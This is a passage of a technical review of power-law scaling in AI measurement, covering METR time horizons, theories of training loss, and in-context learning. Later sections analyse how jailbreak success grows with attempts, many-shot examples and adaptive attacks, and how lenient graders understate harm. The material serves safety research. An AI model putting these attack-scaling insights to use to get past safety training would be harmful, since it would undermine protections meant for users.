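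METR's trend over calendar time raises a similar question, and the main alternative there is faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose the growth rate rose steadily over two years, so that the doubling time fell from 5.2 months to 3.7. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months would match the horizons in those two years to within about 11%. That gap is much smaller than the error bars on a single model's horizon, which METR (2026) put in January at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. If the growth rate kept rising at the same pace, the exponential would be too low by a factor of more than 50 four years later.

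*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth paths to METR's results. The first was exponential, the second added a squared term so that growth speeds up, the third made the logarithm of the horizon follow a power of time, and the fourth levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows when each path predicts the 50% horizon will reach two lengths, with 95% intervals.

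| Growth path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| With a squared term | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power of time | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

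Moss notes that these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The comparison also scored each path on results held out from within the existing data, which tests a forecast less well than holding out the newest models.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the paths would probably fit the earlier trend poorly. When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, although no smooth curve fitted a bend in the trend well.

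In the same post, Moss disputes METR's 80% horizons. In Moss's fit, tasks that take people equally long vary so much in difficulty that an increase of one standard deviation in difficulty is like making the task 4.7 times longer. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty therefore does worse across all tasks of that length. Allowing for this variation reduced Moss's estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon from 21 minutes to less than one minute. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss accepted that the post had misdescribed the method. Barry's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

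### How modelling choices bend the trend

Barry examined these choices more broadly in a March 2026 note for METR, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of two either way |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower |
| Using another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower |
| Correcting for errors in human times | about 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

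Results at one end of a fitted curve can affect the other end. Barry changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, which could only raise the model's success rate, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. There were too few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end.

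Barry also compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but a Weibull curve, a flexible local fit and several other logistic versions did almost as well. The test therefore gave stronger evidence for using fewer parameters than for any particular shape.

Nguyen and Fithian later fitted one flexible shape to all the models together, and it predicted left-out results better than the shared-slope logistic. METR had earlier tried fitting flexible curves to each model separately, without success. Pooling the data can reveal a bend that could not be established from any single model's results.

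These choices matter for the growth trend because they mostly affect the newest models. Lowering the latest horizons by 35% while leaving the older ones alone would shift the latest ones by 0.6 doublings. In the two-year example above, the accelerating path stays within 0.16 doublings of the exponential. A change in the fitted curve could therefore hide real acceleration or falsely suggest it.

The unit of measurement can also bend the trend, even if the speed of AI progress hasn't changed. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a steady improvement in ability would make the horizon grow faster while models pass through that range. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

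Later models serve the same purpose as a test at larger k. METR's November 2026 update found a doubling time of 3.6 months, just below Moss's 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the exponential path. This is some evidence that growth is accelerating, but METR had also added longer tasks. Running the older models on the new tasks would help to separate a change in growth from a change in the test.

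## How far the same explanation carries

The mixture explanation assumes that attempts are independent and that each task has a fixed success rate, which varies from task to task. Other measurements of AI systems follow similar curves even when there are no repeated attempts, or when the attempts influence one another.

### Training loss as a sum over items

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law as developers add training text. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived such a curve for a learner that only memorises. Each example contains one item, and item i comes up with frequency θ_i. The learner gets an item right once it has seen it. After D examples, the chance of an error on the next one is

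error(D) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D.

This is the failure curve for repeated attempts, with θ_i in place of p and each item weighted by how often it comes up.

Suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+z)), with z above zero. The sum then takes three steps:

1. The learner has probably seen the items with θ_i well above 1/D and missed most of those well below it. The cutoff is at the rank R where R^(−(1+z)) is proportional to 1/D, so R grows like D^(1/(1+z)).
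2. The error is roughly the combined frequency of all the rarer items. Adding up i^(−(1+z)) beyond R gives about R^(−z)/z.
3. Substituting for R gives an error proportional to D^(−z/(1+z)).

With z = 0.5, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the exponent is 1 however fast they fall. If there is a finite set of equally common items, the error falls exponentially with the amount of data. Hutter notes that measured exponents are usually below 0.5, so this model matches them only if the data follow something like Zipf's law.

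*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to skills and to model size. It assumes that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. By the second step above, a model that has learned the n most common quanta has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−z). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−z), where N is the total number of parameters. If every quantum requires the same number of examples, the exponent for data is again z/(1+z).

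The model works on data built to fit it. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks with z = 0.4, the networks learned each subtask suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered for each prediction. On log-log axes, group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. From the Pythia models' loss, they expected −1.08. Since z is only the part of the slope beyond 1, the measured z of 0.24 is three times the expected 0.08, and its uncertainty spans at least 0.04 to 0.44. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of just one. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that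 everything models learn is discrete.

The relation between the two exponents allows a sharper test of the quanta model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses an exponent of 0.35 for model size, from a refit of data on DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Given that value, the quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.26 for data. The original Chinchilla study reported 0.28, but the refit gave 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quanta model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

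A fitted exponent also depends on whether the formula includes a constant for the loss that no model can remove. For example, suppose a loss of 2.6 is the sum of a constant 1.8 and another 0.8 that falls with model size, with an exponent of 1/3. When the model becomes 100 times larger, the total falls to 1.97, and a power law fitted without a constant gives an exponent of only 0.06. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the constant can make an exponent less than half its true size. The slope that Michaud and colleagues measured is compatible with an exponent of 0.35 as well as 0.08, so we can't tell from it which is right.

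### Predictions from the text itself

The most demanding test of a data-based theory so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. In their theory, more data helps mainly by letting a model use words further back in the text. The correlation between two tokens falls as a power of the distance between them, with exponent c. The sampling noise in a measured correlation shrinks like 1/√D, where D is now the number of training tokens. Correlations therefore stand out from the noise up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2c)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit with exponent u as the usable context grows, the loss above that limit falls as

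D^(−u/(2c)).

For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, u = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. With no adjustable numbers in the formula, both exponents agreed with the curves of models trained on those texts, within the margins of error over most of the range. Counting word sequences to find u would take far too much text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that u is a property of the text. But the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000.

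This theory still derives one power law from others, but it doesn't need a list of separate items. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from the statistics of language, and doesn't explain why the entropy of language follows a power law.

An older account uses the geometry of the data. If the data vary in d independent directions, a model with N parameters can divide that space into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). Squared error then falls as N^(−2/d). *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the Chinchilla exponent to infer a dimension of about 5.7 for language. The same formula gives 26 for an earlier exponent of 0.076, and the paper attributes the difference to undertrained models. Because both dimensions are calculated from the exponents, they can't test the theory. Hutter mentions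 a better test by Sharma and Kaplan, who measured the dimension separately inside the network and confirmed the relation.

### Power laws without unequal items

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 random links. The walks visited all the points about equally often, and nothing in the data followed a power law. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. Exponential fits had squared errors about 24 times larger for data and 7 times larger for parameters.

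Hutter's exponential for equally common items doesn't apply here, because the next step of a random walk is uncertain even after the model has seen a point. Estimating the next-step probabilities by counting gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D. The transformers improved more slowly than that, and differences in how common the items are can't explain why. The exponential was the only alternative curve tested, so the result doesn't rule out other shapes.

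In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) varied the feature frequencies in artificial data. When the features followed Zipf's law instead of being equally common, the learning curve for classification changed from an S-shape to a power law, as the mixture explanation predicts. For predicting the next token, the curve was a power law in both cases, and Zipf's law didn't change its long-run slope.

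In another theory, the cause is how a model stores what it knows. A model of width m represents each token with m numbers but has to store many more than m features. If it stores only the most common ones, the loss is the combined frequency of the others, which is the quanta sum again. Liu, Liu and Gore studied the alternative, called superposition, in which the model stores all the features as overlapping directions. The squared overlaps of one direction with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/m on average. The resulting interference makes the loss proportional to 1/m.

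In their toy model, this held whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight line, except when a power law was very steep. Across four families of open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the overlap measurements cover only the output layer and don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would be to change the width or the feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

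In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore argue that the scaling exponents of current language models hardly depend on the data. They trace the exponent for training time to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in toy models the size of the scores, s, grows as t^(1/3) with training time t, while the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Both follow if the loss is proportional to 1/s. The slope of the loss with respect to s is then proportional to 1/s², so s grows more slowly as it gets larger. As a result, s³ grows in proportion to t, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

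Averaging could produce the 1/s. The loss on a single clear-cut prediction shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, at a rate that depends on the gap between the best option and the next. If the gaps extend down to zero, the average loss over many predictions falls like 1/s, just as a flat density of p near zero gives an exponent of 1. The 1/s would then come from a mixture of predictions within one model, without requiring a power law in the data.

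When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models, which are hard to reconcile with the 0.14 to 0.19 that text statistics predict. Liu and Gore suggest that text statistics may govern early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many options, and that the softmax may govern later training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that exponents can change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data, so they aren't necessarily properties of the data alone.

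Schaeffer and colleagues hypothesize more generally that the loss is a sum of many terms, and that the slowest-falling power law dominates with enough compute. That would justify leaving the smallest models out of a fit, but it assumes that one of the terms is a power law.

### Prompts with many examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues found power laws in the number of examples, for both harmful answers and ordinary tasks. The model reads all the examples together and answers once, so the number of examples isn't a number of attempts.

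*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) explains the curves by treating the model as a Bayesian learner, which starts with beliefs about what task it faces and updates them with each example. Suppose the model considers only two tasks, and its starting odds are one to a million in favor of the task that matches the examples. If every example doubles those odds, they reach about 1 to 1,000 after 10 examples, 1 to 1 after 20, and 1,000 to 1 after 30. Once the odds are well above even, the probability the model gives to the other task roughly halves with each example, so it falls exponentially.

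A learner that considers a continuous range of possibilities behaves differently. If it starts with every frequency of some outcome equally likely, and then sees n examples without that outcome, it gives the outcome a chance of 1/(n + 2) next time. This is also the average p of the tasks still unsolved after n failures when p starts out uniform. But the spread is in one learner's beliefs instead of across a set of tasks, so a power law in the number of examples is not evidence of a hard tail.

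Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian formula fitted GPT-2 models about as accurately as existing scaling laws, so the fit alone doesn't favour it. Its advantage is that its parameters represent meaningful quantities, such as the prior probability of a task and how much the model learns from each example. In larger models trained to follow instructions, it also predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. In the two-possibility case, training that makes the unwanted behaviour another 1,000 times less likely at the start of the prompt would delay its return by only ten examples. Training that made the model learn less from each example would have a larger effect on long prompts.

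### Attacks that learn from failure

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured attack success against computing effort. They compared four kinds of attack and fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and levels off. In its simplest form it is

success(x) = A · (1 − e^(−cx)),

where x is the effort, A is the ceiling and c sets the speed. In three of the four kinds (optimisation, self-refinement and genetic search), later attempts build on earlier ones. This breaks the assumptions of independence and a fixed p. The horizontal axis also differs, since a unit of computing may buy many attempts of one kind and few of another.

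How much this changes the curve depends on how fast the attacker learns. Suppose independent attempts would give a power law with exponent b = 0.3. If the success probability p on every request instead grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, k attempts have about the same effect as k²/2 independent ones. The failure curve is still a power law, but b doubles to 0.6. If p grows by 1% with each attempt, 1,000 attempts have the same effect as about 2.1 million independent ones, and the curve becomes exponential, with the failure rate halving about every 230 attempts.

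The saturating exponential can also arise without attackers learning. If a share A of requests are equally vulnerable and the attack can never succeed on the remaining 1 − A, independent attempts would give exactly the same curve. Halder and colleagues also found exponential behaviour using independent samples. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could run a whole attack many times on the same request. If the attack learns, its chance of success on the 50th attempt, after 49 failures, should be higher than on the first attempt of a fresh run.

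### Where the hard tail comes from

A hard tail explains the power law for repeated independent attempts, but the tail itself needs explaining. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty. The other is selection, since researchers take more interest in striking patterns such as power laws, so the published cases may not be typical.

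Varied difficulty alone doesn't give a power law. If a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks in each tenfold range of p, from 0.001% up to 100%, every tenfold increase in attempts would solve about another 20% of the tasks. The failure curve would be a straight line on a plot where only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. A power law with b = 0.3 requires each tenfold range to contain half as many tasks as the range above it. Designers might produce something like this by including fewer problems as difficulty increases, but the conjecture doesn't explain why the ratio between neighboring ranges should stay constant.

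Biroli's comparison of a model with and without safety training partly tests the design conjecture. Both versions received the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain why only the safety-trained one had a long tail. Prompts still matter, since Hughes and colleagues found that different models tend to resist the same requests.

Researchers do report curves with other shapes, such as Llama 3 8B's unusually fast collapse under attack, but we can't tell from these published exceptions how many unremarkable curves went unreported. A direct test of selection would be to choose a list of models and benchmarks in advance, fit every curve and report the share that follow a power law. Drawing tasks at random from real use instead of from a benchmark would also test the design conjecture.

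### One spread, several mechanisms

Even a perfectly measured distribution of p wouldn't show what happens inside a model, because the three mechanisms in this table all produce a power-law failure curve with b = 0.3.

| Mechanism | What varies between tasks | Value that gives b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success requires crossing a barrier of height E, with p = e^(−E) | E, with an exponential distribution | average E of 3.3 |
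| Success requires a chain of steps, each with a 50% chance | number of steps, with an exponential distribution | average of 4.8 steps |
| p is proportional to how often a needed fact appears in the training text | frequency of the fact, following Zipf's law | z of 0.43 |

In the first two mechanisms, the share of tasks with p below x is exactly x^b, because a barrier and a chain of steps are described by the same formula. Neither mechanism assumes a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) uses barriers in this way to explain how networks learn, with exponentially distributed barriers producing waiting times that follow a power law. The third mechanism starts from a power law in the data and assumes that common facts come up on the test more often than rare ones.

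Changing the test conditions could help identify the mechanism when curve fitting can't. If chains of steps are responsible, giving the model the first half of every solution should halve the average number of remaining steps and double b to 0.6. If rare facts are responsible, a model trained on more text about them should improve on tasks that require those facts and hardly at all on others. In a barrier model where randomness in sampling acts like temperature, b should rise in proportion to that temperature.

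Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted Beta parameters aren't universal constants. The parameters depend on the set of requests, the attack, the model and the grader. A grader that randomly misses nine out of ten harmful answers divides every p by ten. That leaves the exponent unchanged but, with b = 0.3, doubles the measured failure rate at large k. If the grader misses a larger share of the harmful answers to the most resistant requests, the measured b also falls, even though the model is the same.
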